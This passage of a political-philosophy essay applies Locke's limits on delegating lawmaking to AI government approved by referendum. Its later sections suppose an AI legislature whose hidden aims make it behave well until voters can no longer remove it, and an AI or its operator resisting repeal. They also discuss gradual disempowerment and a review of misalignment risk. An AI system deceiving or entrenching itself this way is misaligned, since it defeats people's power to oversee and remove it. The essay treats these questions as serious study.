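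Article V of the Constitution provides the lawful way to change the grant. Two thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, or two thirds of the state legislatures can require Congress to call a convention to propose one. Three quarters of the states, or 38 of the 50, must then ratify it through their legislatures or conventions, as Congress chooses.

Citizens do not vote directly on amendments to the US Constitution. Ohio tried to change this by requiring a referendum before it ratified any amendment, and in 1919 its voters narrowly rejected the ban on alcohol that their legislature had already ratified. In *Hawke v. Smith* (1920), the Supreme Court held that the vote had no effect because Article V gives the decision to legislatures or conventions, not the electorate. The procedure also does not guarantee that a national majority supports an amendment. Ratification takes 38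 states, and at the 2020 census the 38 least populous had about 40 per cent of the country's people. However, an amendment is unlikely to pass with so little support because proposing one through Congress requires two thirds of the House of Representatives.

Legislators would therefore both propose and ratify an amendment that gave Congress's powers to somebody else, unless Congress chose ratification by state conventions, as it has done only once. Such an amendment would be lawful, even though section 141 seems to forbid it, because the Constitution gives those legislators, acting together and by large majorities, the power to change who makes the laws. Article V is therefore a permission of the kind Rutherforth described. Anyone who accepts that an amendment could transfer lawmaking power accepts his view that a people can grant in advance the right to transfer it.

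Some Americans have argued that the people can also act outside Article V. James Wilson told Pennsylvania's ratifying convention that the people may change their constitutions whenever and however they please, and the legal scholar Akhil Amar has defended amendment by a simple majority of the nation's voters. The argument fits the history of 1787 fairly well. But acting outside Article V takes away the protection that an agreed procedure gives the losing side, and somebody still has to call the vote, write the question and decide who may take part. If the government of the day does all that, it can use the people's supposed power to free itself from the constitution.

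### Lisbon and the surrender of statehood

In 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide how much lawmaking a parliament may give away under a clause that permits transfers. Article 23 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, allows the federation to transfer sovereign powers to the European Union by statute, but a transfer that changes the substance of the Basic Law needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber. The Treaty of Lisbon extended the Union's powers, and several complainants, including the member of parliament Peter Gauweiler, argued that it left the German parliament with too little to decide and so made their right to elect its members meaningless.

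On 30 June 2009 the Court let Germany join the treaty, but it found that an accompanying statute gave the two chambers too small a part in later European decisions. It also held that German institutions may not let the Union decide how far its own powers extend, and may not give up the country's statehood by taking it into a European federal state. The Court reserved that last step to the German people, who would have to declare their will directly, because it would transfer sovereignty irrevocably.

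The Court relied partly on the difference between lending power and giving it away. Under the treaty the Union has only the powers that its members confer on it, and any member may leave. A German parliament can therefore lend much of its lawmaking power by the required majority, but it cannot make the loan permanent. The judgment amounts to Rutherforth's default with a limit on what can be permitted. Article 23 does permit transfers, but the judges would not read it as permitting the complete surrender that section 141 was most clearly written to forbid.

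The Court's reasoning is awkward because it requires more direct consent for leaving the constitution than anyone obtained for adopting it. An appointed council drafted the Basic Law and the state parliaments approved it in 1949, but the German people never voted on it directly. Article 146 mentions a future constitution that the German people freely adopt, but it doesn't specify who would draft it or what majority it would need. The judges also decide when a vote is needed. They named criminal law, the use of force and the main decisions on taxing and spending as especially sensitive, which gives them plenty of room to find that a later treaty has gone too far.

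These are reasons to write a better procedure more than to let a parliament decide alone. The judges' basic point is sound, because legislators are the people's agents, and even a two-thirds majority of them does not have the people's own authority.

The Irish people, who had no vote on the Union of 1800, now vote on treaties of this sort. In *Crotty v. An Taoiseach* (1987), Ireland's Supreme Court held that the government could not ratify part of an earlier European treaty without a constitutional amendment, which requires a referendum. Irish voters rejected the Treaty of Lisbon in June 2008, with 53 per cent against. The government obtained assurances on tax, military neutrality and other matters, then held a second referendum in October 2009, in which 67 per cent voted in favour.

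A second vote is not illegitimate in itself, since people can change their minds and the assurances met some of their objections. But a government has an advantage over its opponents if it may repeat the question after a no and never has to repeat it after a yes. That advantage is tolerable when the country can later leave, but it would be much more serious if a single yes were irreversible.

### What a vote can cure

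A popular vote can appoint a new lawmaker, which a legislature cannot do by its own transfer. The new lawmaker would then be among those whom the people "have Chosen, and Authorised", in the words of section 141. But this is true only if the vote changes the terms on which the old lawmakers hold their power, and if it is good evidence that the people knew whom they were choosing and could have said no.

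A procedure can meet some of these requirements without meeting others. The New York school referendum was excellent evidence of what people wanted, but it did not change the state's constitution. An Article V amendment ratified by 38 legislatures would change the US Constitution beyond any legal doubt, even if most citizens had never expressed a view on it. Bonaparte's plebiscite put a new constitution in place with the support of millions who had little opportunity to refuse. An ordinary general election usually meets the requirements least well, because voters are choosing people to exercise the existing power and are considering many other issues.

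Australia's constitution combines the two requirements better than most. Parliament proposes an amendment, and voters must then approve it by a national majority and by majorities in at least four of the six states. A transfer of lawmaking power approved this way would change the grant by the agreed method, and each voter would have had a direct say on a text available in advance. Australians have approved only 8 of the 45 amendments put to them, so a government can hardly treat their consent as a formality.

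Even this procedure binds some people who did not approve the transfer. Locke argues in section 97 that citizens who voted no are bound because they belong to a community that decides this way, but his argument is only as good as his account of how they came to belong. Children and later generations have not voted at all. They have less to object to if they can reverse the transfer by the same procedure, but a permanent transfer leaves them with lawmakers whom only their predecessors chose.

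Popular approval can show that a lawmaker's authority comes from the people, but not that the people had every power they tried to give. The German court left open whether certain basic principles would bind even a whole people making a new constitution. A properly appointed new lawmaker is also still only a trustee. Locke applied his other limits to every legislature "in all Forms of Government", so one that took property at will or ruled by sudden decrees could not justify this by pointing to the referendum that created it.

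## Is there power that even a whole people cannot hand over?

Locke thought there was some power that even a whole people could not hand over. His rule in section 141 concerns who may appoint a lawmaker, and a people can satisfy it by making the appointment itself. In section 135, he limits how much power any lawmaker can receive: "no Body can transfer to another more power than he has in himself". That limit applies even when a people votes unanimously, by the proper procedure, for a ruler everyone knows. It also applies whoever the ruler is. In section 239, Locke wrote that a people loses its liberty just as much when one of its own enslaves it as when a foreign nation does.

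### What one person cannot give away

In section 23, Locke argues that nobody can sell himself into slavery, by which he means subjection to a master who may kill him at any time. He thinks people have no right to end their own lives, because God made them and they belong to God. They therefore can't give that right to a master.

Olsthoorn (2020), in *Self-Ownership and Despotism*, stresses that Locke thought selling oneself into slavery was impossible, not just wrong. If a woman sells a piano she promised her mother she would keep, she ought not to have sold it, but the buyer still owns it. If she had only rented the piano, the buyer would get nothing. Locke thought a contract of slavery was like the sale of the rented piano. In Olsthoorn's reading, people own their "persons", so they may choose whose authority to accept, but they hold their lives more like tenants than owners.

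People can still agree to very hard terms. In section 24, Locke says the servants in the Bible who sold themselves did so "only to drudgery, not to slavery". Their master had to release them at a fixed time, and had to free a servant at once if he knocked out the servant's eye or tooth. Locke thought any agreement limiting the master's power creates service, not slavery.

Locke made one exception: a person who starts an unjust war forfeits his life, and the victim may enslave him instead of killing him. Welchman (1995), in *Locke on Slavery and Inalienable Rights*, observes that Locke was "not himself above pleading for slavery when it suited him". But the exception cannot justify absolute power over a whole country, because it covers only those who took part in the aggression, not their children. Olsthoorn and Van Apeldoorn (2021), in *The Value of Methodological Pluralism in the Study of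 Locke on Slavery*, conclude that no political community could meet Locke's conditions for this kind of rule.

### From one person to a whole people

For Locke, a legislature's power is the joint power of all the members of society. If no member has arbitrary power over anyone's life, all of them together have none either. In section 149, Locke therefore says that no "Society of Men" can deliver its preservation to someone else's arbitrary will. Because the people never had such a power to give, they may resist a ruler who tries to use it.

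Locke calls a general's power to send soldiers to their deaths absolute but not arbitrary, because the general has it only for the sake of everyone's safety. A power is arbitrary if no purpose limits its use, however large or small the power is. A person may risk his own life to protect others, so he can let a general decide when he must, but he cannot let the general shoot him for amusement.

In section 168, Locke says a people also "cannot part with" its judgement of whether its ruler has kept his trust, since that would give him liberty to destroy them. If they agreed that he alone would decide and he then set out to destroy them, they would have to accept his word that he was doing no such thing. The people can use this judgement only to decide whether to "appeal to Heaven", Locke's phrase for taking up arms and leaving God to judge the cause. They cannot sit as a court whose verdicts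 officials must obey.

Locke expected people to judge by the general direction of events. In section 210 he imagines passengers whose captain keeps steering for Algiers, a port notorious for the sale of captives. Storms and leaks may turn the ship aside for a while, but if the captain always returns to that course, the passengers can tell where he is taking them.

### Why absolute rule is not civil government

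Locke's basic complaint about absolute monarchy was that a subject has nobody to appeal to if the king injures him. In section 93, he granted that absolute monarchies, like other governments, have laws and courts to settle quarrels between subjects. But he compared the king to a farmer who stops his animals from hurting each other because he profits from their work. Locke wanted laws that protect people from the ruler too, and wrote in section 94 that "No Man in Civil Society can be exempted from the Laws of it."

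In section 137 Locke compares two dangers. One person faces 100,000 individuals who each act alone, and another faces a single man who commands 100,000. The first can defend himself against an attacker or find allies, and most of the 100,000 will never want to hurt him. The second has given up his means of defence, and the commander can suddenly decide to turn the whole force on him. He adds that nobody can be sure the commander's will is better than other people's. Standing laws reduce the danger because people then know their duty and rulers have known limits.

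Locke admitted that some rulers are better than others, but his argument implies that even an excellent ruler does not make absolute power safe. In sections 165 and 166, he says that the English let their wisest princes act without the law, and sometimes against it, because they could see that the results were good. He grants that such "god-like princes" had some claim to arbitrary power. But he repeats a saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors claim a right to do what the good ones did.

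The argument has a weak point, because Locke concedes in section 168 that no judge on earth can decide between a legislature and its people. An elected parliament therefore has no superior to hear complaints against it either. The difference is partly one of degree. When an assembly breaks up, its members live under the laws they made, and a court can try any of them for theft. Locke allowed a people to give lawmaking to one man, but he also thought that a single lawmaker would naturally hold the executive power. Such a man would seem to be an absolute monarch unless he obeyed his own laws and let judges enforce them against him.

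### A legislature that lasts for ever

In section 243, the last in the book, Locke seems to withdraw much of this. He says that a people may place lawmaking in an assembly "to continue in them and their Successors", and may authorize it to provide those successors. The people then cannot resume their power "whilst that Government lasts". (This also supports Thomas Rutherforth's view that a people could permit its lawmakers to pass on their power.) If a people can do all this, it isn't obvious what power it has kept.

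The words "whilst that Government lasts" remove most of the conflict with section 149, because lawmakers who betray their trust bring the government to an end. Under section 149, too, the people's supreme power "can never take place till the Government be dissolved". The people therefore cannot dismiss a lasting legislature because it is dull or they have changed their minds, but they can remove one that turns against them.

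This reading makes Locke consistent, but it depends on keeping apart three descriptions of power that people often run together:

- Power is perpetual if it has no end date. The US Congress has perpetual power, although voters can replace its members and an amendment can reduce what it may do.
- Power is irrevocable if those who gave it cannot take it back. Locke accepts that a people may be unable to recall power at will, but not that it could be unable to recall power after a betrayal.
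- Power is unaccountable if nobody can make its holder answer for how he uses it. A dictator whom a country appoints for six months, with no court or assembly able to stop him, has temporary power that is unaccountable while it lasts.

Locke thought that nobody can give away the power to kill people at will, even for a week. He would therefore have objected to the six-month dictator if the man had that power, but he did not object to power merely because it was perpetual.

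A comparison in section 207 suggests why Locke cared so much about being able to take power back. He says I may kill a highwayman who demands my purse at sword-point, even if it holds less than a shilling, but I may not hurt a man who refuses to return £100 I gave him to hold, as long as he doesn't threaten my life. The second man costs me far more, but a court can make him repay me, and no court can bring me back to life. Similarly, a people that can undo a grant of power has time to see how its new lawmaker behaves, while one that cannot has the same reason as the highwayman's victim to act early.

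Locke said that a people may act before tyranny is complete. He was thinking of rulers who are already plotting it, but the same reasoning counts against a grant of power that leaves people with a right to resist and no practical way to do so.

### What parents cannot do for their children

Another limit concerns later generations. In section 116, Locke says that a father "cannot, by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity". Children owe their parents obedience while they are young, but a grown son is as free as his father was, so his father can no more give away the son's liberty than a stranger's.

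Locke explains in section 117 how a legislature can still last for ever. New members consent "separately in their turns", as each comes of age, so nobody notices their consent and the country never has a fresh founding. Each young adult joins a community that already has a government and accepts the terms he finds.

Locke made this consent fairly easy to obtain. A father can leave his land to his son on condition that the son belongs to the same country, so a son who wants the land must accept that country's government. A son who refuses may sell what he owns and join another commonwealth, or help start a new one in an empty part of the world. Hume's poor peasant could do neither, so his staying at home is weak evidence that he consented.

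But the principle in section 116 doesn't depend on Locke's account of how children consent. If a country voted this year to hand over lawmaking irreversibly, in about seventy years nearly everyone living under the arrangement would have been a child, or not yet born, when the vote was held. Even a unanimous vote could not show that they agreed. If they could change the arrangement but kept it, that would be at least some evidence that they accept it.

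### If consent makes power legitimate, why limit it?

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes had already defended absolute rule by consent in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people who set up a sovereign authorise everything he does, so each subject counts as an author of the sovereign's acts and cannot accuse him of injustice. On this view, as Mack summarises it in *The Essential John Locke* (2022), the sovereign's commands define what is just, whatever they are.

 

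George Lawson, a contemporary of Hobbes, found in Hobbes's book only "an absolute power, and absolute slavery". Luban, in *Hobbesian Slavery*, thinks this reading doesn't fit well with Hobbes's own remarks about slaves.

Hobbes thought such people were sensible, because he believed that life without a government was a war of everyone against everyone and that almost any ruler was better. If people tried to limit the sovereign, they would need someone to judge whether he had obeyed those limits, and a quarrel over that judge could bring the war back.

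The American philosopher Robert Nozick started from liberty and reached a similar conclusion about individuals. Olsthoorn quotes his remark that "a free system will allow" a person to sell himself into slavery. Competent adults may join an army, take vows of lifelong obedience or sail alone around the world. Forbidding them to make a bargain because it is bad for them treats them as children. The same applies to a whole people. If all authority comes from them, it is hard to say who has the authority to forbid them to give it away.

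Locke's argument from God's ownership of life may not refute his opponents. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius agreed that human life belongs to God, yet he thought that individuals and entire peoples could enslave themselves. Olsthoorn and Van Apeldoorn (2022) show in *'This Man is my Property'* that these views are consistent, because Grotius held that a master gets a right to the slave's service for life but no right to kill him. They think this is the same as the "drudgery" that Locke permitted. On this view, a people could accept an absolute ruler without giving him anything that belongs to God. Olsthoorn and Van Apeldoorn conclude that Locke's argument relies on unusual definitions and is weaker than most readers believe.

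Locke has a partial answer. The servants in his example had a release date and a remedy if their master injured them. A servant for life with no remedy depends entirely on his master's goodwill. A ruler who can send anyone to the most dangerous work, and doesn't have to hear complaints, can kill people without any formal right to do so. In section 23, Locke says that freedom from arbitrary power is "closely joined with" a person's preservation. This argument is about safety, so it doesn't depend on God. But it shows only that such a bargain is dangerous, not that it is impossible.

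### How much depends on Locke's theology?

Scholars disagree about how much of Locke's case depends on God. In *Inalienable Rights and Locke's Argument for Limited Government*, Glenn calls the ban on suicide the "indispensable" basis of Locke's arguments against slavery and for limited government. Mack thinks the appeal to God's ownership is a weak argument even for believers, because it implies that a murderer wrongs God and not the victim. He finds three better arguments for natural liberty in Locke, including that each person has purposes of her own, so nobody exists for other people's use.

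Mack's arguments explain why nobody may subordinate a person against her will, but they don't explain why she may not agree to it, which is the subject of Nozick's remark. Locke seems to need God to explain that, and Olsthoorn reports that modern Lockeans who have dropped the theology waver over whether people can sell themselves into slavery. They could say that a right to end one's own life is different from a right to let someone else end it at any time, because a person who plans to end her own life can change her mind until the last moment, while a slave's life depends on his master's decision. That difference is a good reason for courts to refuse to enforce a slavery contract, but it doesn't prove that nobody could make one.

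The case of a whole people is different because some would be giving away power over others. In section 135, Locke denies that anyone has arbitrary power over himself "or over any other", and the denial of power over others does not depend on theology. Suppose 990 people out of 1,000 vote for a ruler with unlimited power. Even if each of the 990 owned his own life completely and could give it away, none of them would own the lives of the other ten, or of the children.

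Hobbes would say that the ten agreed to accept the majority's choice when they joined. Locke replies that they joined for protection, so they agreed to follow the majority only for that purpose. A defender of unlimited consent would have to show that every member had clearly agreed to accept any ruler at all and that each new adult had agreed to the same terms, a standard no country has come close to meeting.

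Locke also argues from what people could sensibly have meant. In section 137 he says nobody can suppose that people intended to give anyone arbitrary power, "had they a power so to do". Those last words show that he thought the argument would work even if they had that power. It rests on his claim in section 131 that no rational creature changes his condition to make it worse. But this is a presumption about people's intentions, which clear evidence could overturn. Locke almost admits this in section 163, where he says that if men were "so void of reason, and brutish" as to accept such terms, a prince might indeed have arbitrary power.

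Hobbes would deny that people who submit to an absolute ruler make themselves worse off, but he was comparing absolute rule with no government at all. People who could have a limited government would gain little by giving up the right to remove a ruler who turned on them. Even Hobbes allowed a subject to resist men who came to kill him, whatever the subject had promised, although he did not think this made the sovereign's order unjust.

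So without appealing to God, Locke probably cannot show that a competent adult lacks the power to submit to a master, or that a small group lacks the power to do so unanimously. Monks do something like this when they vow to obey an abbot for life, though modern states will not force a monk who leaves to return. Locke can still show that a majority has no right to impose such a master on everyone else.

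### Conditions of a valid grant

Locke never listed what a valid grant of lawmaking power requires, but most of the conditions below come from his arguments. These conditions don't depend on his theology when the grant will bind people who never agreed to it.

1. The people make the grant themselves, by a procedure that can change who holds the power, and they are free to refuse.
2. The grant gives power only for the good of those who will live under it, and never a power to destroy or enslave them.
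3. The lawmaker governs by standing laws that people can know in advance, and those who run the government have to obey them too.
4. Anyone whom the government injures can complain to a judge whom it does not control.
5. The people keep the right to judge whether the lawmaker has broken its trust, and the practical means to remove it if it has.
6. Later generations can change the arrangement, because their parents could not consent for them. (Locke asked for less, since he thought it enough that they could leave.)

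## Would government by AI, approved by popular vote, be an illegitimate delegation?

"Government by AI" could mean a program that helps a clerk word a bill, or a machine that makes every law and that nobody can switch off. Four arrangements cover most of the range:

1. **AI drafting.** An AI system writes bills, and human lawmakers decide whether to enact them.
2. **Repealable AI rulemaking.** A statute lets an AI system make binding rules on some subject, and the legislature can repeal the statute.
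3. **An AI legislature.** The system makes all the laws, under a constitution that the people can change.
4. **Permanent AI rule.** The system makes all the laws, and nobody has any means of removing it.

AI drafting transfers no lawmaking power as long as the lawmakers really decide, so Locke's rule doesn't require the people to approve it. Whether repealable AI rulemaking is legitimate depends on whether Locke forbade legislatures to lend lawmaking power or only to give it away. The people might be able to set up an AI legislature, but an assembly cannot, because section 141 reserves the appointment of legislators to the people. Popular approval may not be enough for permanent AI rule, because there are limits on the power that even a whole people can hand over.

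A legislature that lets AI draft its laws can easily end up letting AI decide them. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who had proposed it, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. He told the Associated Press that his colleagues would never have voted on it if they had known. It was still their law, because they had a short text that they could judge for themselves. If the council passed 400 pages from ChatGPT every week without reading them, the procedure would look the same, but the councillors would no longer be making the laws in any sense that Locke cared about.

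### What governments have done so far

The United Arab Emirates is building an AI system to help draft legislation. It is meant to connect legislation with court rulings, public services and public opinion, find gaps in the law, and propose drafts for specialists to review. It would also track how officials enforce each law and measure its effects as they happen. According to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), a newspaper report of a speech by the secretary general of the cabinet, the government wants to issue legislation up to 70 per cent faster. It hopes to offer the system to government bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027.

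A new UAE federal decree-law, reported on 8 December 2026, lets federal bodies use AI in making decisions without amending each statute first. Al Amir reports in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* that AI systems may not exercise discretion that the law gives to those bodies, and that using them does not count as a transfer or delegation of powers. Declaring that no power has been delegated doesn't make it true if officials approve whatever the system recommends. The ban on discretion is a more serious limit, though its effect will depend on how closely people check the results.

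Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026) adds that the amount of human review varies with the risk and with how independently the system works. The decree-law exempts tools that only generate text, analyse information or make suggestions, so it may not cover a simple drafting tool at all. It keeps existing rights of appeal. Officials must also tell people when AI played a substantial part in a decision that affects their legal position, subject to secrecy and security.

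Albania went further in name in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, gave ministerial rank to Diella, a chatbot assigned to fight corruption in public contracts. A state agency had built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). A year after the appointment, the agency was under investigation for allegedly rigging bids, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

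Even so, Diella is not a lawmaker. Choosing contractors under existing law is part of what Locke called execution, which section 153 lets a legislature assign to others. Rama called Diella an "instrument" of artificial intelligence at the United Nations on 25 September 2026, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape the state's decisions. The investigation is some reason to take that question seriously, because Diella's inability to take bribes offers little protection if the people who maintain it can be bribed.

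No country has made an AI system its legislature. There is some evidence about whether voters would want one, but it is old. IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to respondents' data. In the results, published in 2021, 51 per cent of Europeans were in favour. Support was 66 per cent in Spain and 75 per cent in China, while 69 per cent of the British and 60 per cent of Americans were opposed.

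In the same university's survey two years earlier, only a quarter of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. The change may come as much from the wording as from a shift in opinion, since a question about having fewer politicians gives people who dislike them an extra reason to say yes. Neither question mentioned handing over all lawmaking, or whether voters could reverse the decision. Both surveys also came before ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what people think now that more than a billion use AI.

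### A vote of 70 per cent

Imagine a country of 10 million eligible voters and 3 million children, whose constitution can be amended by a simple majority in a referendum. On an amendment that gives all lawmaking to a named AI system, 5.6 million people vote yes, 2.4 million vote no and 2 million don't vote. The amendment passes with 70 per cent of the vote, but the people who voted yes are only 43 per cent of those who will live under the system's laws.

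Suppose first that the amendment contains every safeguard. Voters can repeal it by another simple majority. The system must govern through general laws that it publishes in advance. Human judges, whom neither the system nor its operators choose, hear complaints against the government. A public agency runs the system, and its staff must obey the system's laws like everyone else.

Government by AI, if approved by popular vote, meets the conditions for a valid grant about as well as most constitutions do. The people have changed the grant themselves, by an agreed procedure, and could have refused, so the old legislature has not transferred anything. Applying section 141 to an AI extends Locke's argument, since he never considered a lawmaker that wasn't human. But his objection to lawmakers whom the people did not appoint does not apply here.

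If only the right of repeal were removed, the voters would have alienated the power, and the arrangement would fail the conditions about removal and later generations even if every law were excellent. Twenty years later, all 3 million children would have grown up, and even if nine tenths of the country wanted human lawmakers back, it would have no lawful way to get them.

A high threshold for repeal could have nearly the same effect as a ban on repeal. If repeal required 75 per cent of the vote, a majority as large as the one that approved the system could not remove it. Similarly, a simple majority of Congress cannot take back power it has delegated to the President if the President vetoes the repeal. Locke insisted only that a people can recover its power after those who hold it betray their trust. Requiring that the system be no harder to end than to approve extends his argument to protect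 people who were too young to vote on it.

Even if the right of repeal were restored, the system might govern by individual orders, setting a separate speed limit for each driver and a separate tax for each shop, and revising them every hour. No human assembly would have time for this, but Locke's text already contains objections to it. He wrote in section 142 that laws are "not to be varied in particular Cases", and in section 137 that people would be worse off than without government if they had to obey "unknown Wills".

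A published formula would satisfy Locke even if it gave everyone a different result, as long as people could use it to find out what the law required of them. Income tax, which a defender of the system might cite, meets this condition because taxpayers with different bills can all look up the rates and work out what they owe in advance. But if a driver can learn the speed limit only by asking the system, and the answer may change before she gets home, she is subject to the system's will and not to a law.

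Suppose instead that the laws are general but the system also decides every complaint about them. A baker claims that a new law has unconstitutionally closed her shop, and another copy of the same model hears her case. Although it may well be faster and better informed than a human court, both copies are likely to make the same mistakes, and the baker has nobody to turn to outside the government that closed her shop. Locke makes this complaint about absolute monarchs in section 91, where he looks for a judge who could decide "fairly, and indifferently, and with Authority". An AI judge that other people had built and controlled might meet that description, since Locke asked for independence and did not say the judge had to be human.

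In the final case, the courts are restored and a private company runs the system. Voters approved a named system, but the company can retrain it, and next year's version may make different laws from the one they approved. The amendment could have approved a method of updating the model, just as a people may approve hereditary succession, perhaps with public tests and a vote on each major change. But if the company updates the model at will, it creates a new legislator each time without anyone's permission. The same is true if the system trains its own successor, unless the amendment clearly gives the kind of permission that Rutherforth thought possible.

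### Is it enough that the people chose it?

Supporters of the amendment could say that these safeguards are good ideas but the vote is valid without them. Locke left the choice of lawmaker to the people and required no test of wisdom. If 5.6 million adults know what they are choosing and choose it freely, anyone who strikes down the result claims an authority over them that nobody voted for. The losing side has no special complaint, since it would also have had to accept a human legislature it had voted against. An AI legislature approved by 70 per cent of voters last year also has a more recent claim to popular consent than the US Congress does.

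This is a strong argument against letting a court or an outgoing parliament veto the version with every safeguard. It is a much weaker defense of an irrevocable grant of lawmaking power, because it rests on the authority of majorities. If this year's majority can appoint a lawmaker, a majority twenty years from now should presumably be able to dismiss that lawmaker.

Some constitutions prevent later majorities from changing certain provisions. Germany's, for example, forbids any amendment that abolishes the protection of human dignity. That clause limits what every government may do, whereas an irrevocable handover does almost the opposite, because it protects one particular holder of power from the people it governs.

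Locke's point that no majority owns other people's lives is also an objection to the vote. The 5.6 million are choosing for 7.4 million others as well, and they have no right to leave those people without protection against the lawmaker, whether that is an AI or a king.

### Would revocable power stay revocable?

On another view, a popular vote can authorise an AI legislature, but only if the people can take the power back. This view is attractive because nobody needs to settle in advance whether the system is wise or has a mind. Voters can try it, as they might try a new voting system, and return to human lawmakers if they dislike the laws. This view goes further than Locke's idea of a trust, since it would let the people take power back merely because they had changed their minds.

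But a right to repeal the amendment may become useless even if no one abolishes it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that elections are only part of what keeps states responsive to their citizens. States also need people to pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the police and the army. A government that treats them too badly loses money and cooperation, and may eventually face a revolt. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than voting, and that AI could remove it.

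They compare the result to states funded by oil. Such a government has less need to keep its people productive and content, and can buy the loyalty of the few whose support it needs. If AI systems did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, every government might be in that position. AI could also replace many of the police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order. The law might become too complicated for people to follow without the help of more AI.

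Suppose that twenty years after the vote in the country of 13 million, a tenth of tax revenue comes from wages, machines do most of the policing, and hardly anyone under fifty has ever drafted a statute. The system has governed well enough, but a majority now votes to repeal the amendment. Under the constitution, lawmaking returns to a human assembly the next morning. The assembly needs a budget by the end of the month and has nobody who understands the old one, so it has to ask the system or the company that maintains it for help. If either resists, a general strike will achieve little, because the country no longer depends on the strikers' work.

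That possibility also weakens Locke's last remedy, armed resistance. His commander of 100,000 men needs them to keep obeying him, a difficulty that a ruler with an army of machines doesn't have. This extends Locke's argument to something he could not have foreseen, but it bears directly on his claim that a people can always recover its power from a trustee who betrays it.

Kulveit and colleagues offer mechanisms and historical comparisons more than measurements, and the comparisons don't all support the same conclusion. Norway earns a lot from oil and its voters still change their governments, though it was a democracy long before it found any. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume AI will improve without interruption while people gradually lose influence. If progress stalled, or people reacted strongly to the first serious losses,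 there would be more time to change course.

The same problem could arise without an AI legislature. Kulveit and colleagues expect that politicians may come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A country could drift this way from AI drafting to something much closer to permanent AI rule without ever voting on it. A referendum on openly handing over power would at least make people notice what they were giving up.

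The country could make repeal more practical by letting the amendment lapse every four years unless voters renewed it. It could also keep a human assembly with its own staff, and have it govern for a month each year so that some people still knew how to govern. Human control of the police and the courts would matter even more. But these precautions all take time and money, and give up some of the efficiency that made the handover attractive. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries to feel pressure to drop such precautions when their rivals do, and they write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

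### Can voters tell whether it has kept its trust?

The people also have to know when to use their right of repeal. Locke's passengers could tell from the ship's course that their captain was taking them to Algiers, but that test works only if a ruler's bad intentions show in time. An AI system with aims that its makers did not intend might pass good laws until voters could no longer remove it, so they would see no "long train of abuses" while they could still act.

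Specialists cannot yet rule this out. The AI company Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning unintended aims of this kind, was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that claim for METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

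An AI system able to write all of a country's laws would be much more capable than the models of July 2026, so the main reason for thinking those models safe would not apply to it. This weakens the case for making such a system a legislature.

Jurkovic and colleagues also had limited information, because they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. The company could veto their review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, they did not change their conclusions, and they expected later reviews to have different terms. Still, voters could hardly trust an election inspector who saw only the candidate's own report and needed the candidate's permission to publish.

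Voters can't see into a politician's mind either, and democracies survive electing people who lie to them, partly because power is spread among people with different aims. In an assembly of 500, some members will expose a plot for honourable reasons and others out of jealousy. If one model makes all the laws, or 500 copies of it do, a single hidden flaw may affect every vote. Locke's account in section 94 of why peoples moved lawmaking into "collective Bodies of Men" supports this worry, although he was thinking of how assemblies make each lawmaker obey the law, not of how members catch each other's faults.

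These objections are not permanent, because researchers may learn to check a model's aims more reliably than anyone can check a person's. A vote to appoint a system that had passed such a check would deserve more respect than a vote held now, which would rest mostly on the system's record of good behaviour. A system with hidden aims would also have strong reason to build such a record.

### Could an AI system live under its own laws?

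Some people would reject an AI legislature whatever the voters decided, because they think an AI system cannot be a trustee. Their best evidence from Locke is in sections 94 and 138. In the first, he says that people did not feel safe until every lawmaker was subject, "equally with other the meanest Men", to the laws he had helped to make. In the second, he says that people have little to fear for their property from assemblies whose members go home afterwards as "Subjects under the common Laws of their Country". A member who votes for a tax on bread has to pay it, and if she lets the police search houses without a warrant, they may search hers.

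An AI system doesn't buy food, own a house, or have children who will have to live with its mistakes, and it can't go to prison. It also never needs to adjourn. In section 138, Locke warns specifically about a legislature that is "always in being", because its members will tend to think that they have "a distinct interest, from the rest of the Community".

But Locke did not say that this danger made a legislature invalid. He thought a people could lawfully choose a permanent assembly or a single lawmaker. Besides, the danger he described was that rulers would "increase their own Riches and Power", and a machine may have no use for riches. In section 92 he mocked anyone who thinks that "absolute Power purifies Mens Bloods, and corrects the baseness of Humane Nature". A supporter of AI government could agree with him and answer that the system has no human nature to correct.

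That answer is only half convincing. A system without greed can still have aims that harm people, and its owners may be as prone to greed as any king. Living under the law also does more than restrain lawmakers' greed. It teaches them things they would not learn from the statute, such as what it is like to queue at a benefits office. An AI system might learn these things by studying millions of complaints, and might then understand them better than any member of parliament, but it would still have nothing to lose if it ignored the complaints.

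A trustee must also be able to owe a duty. Locke wrote in section 135 that the law of nature binds "Legislators as well as others", and it can guide only those who can understand it. In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he used "person" for "intelligent agents capable of a law, and happiness and misery". Today's AI systems can discuss a law and usually follow one, but nobody knows whether they can be happy or miserable. If they can't, they are not persons in Locke's sense, and it is hard to say how one could betray a trust rather than just malfunction. Locke did not connect this definition with lawmaking, so this argument extends his view.

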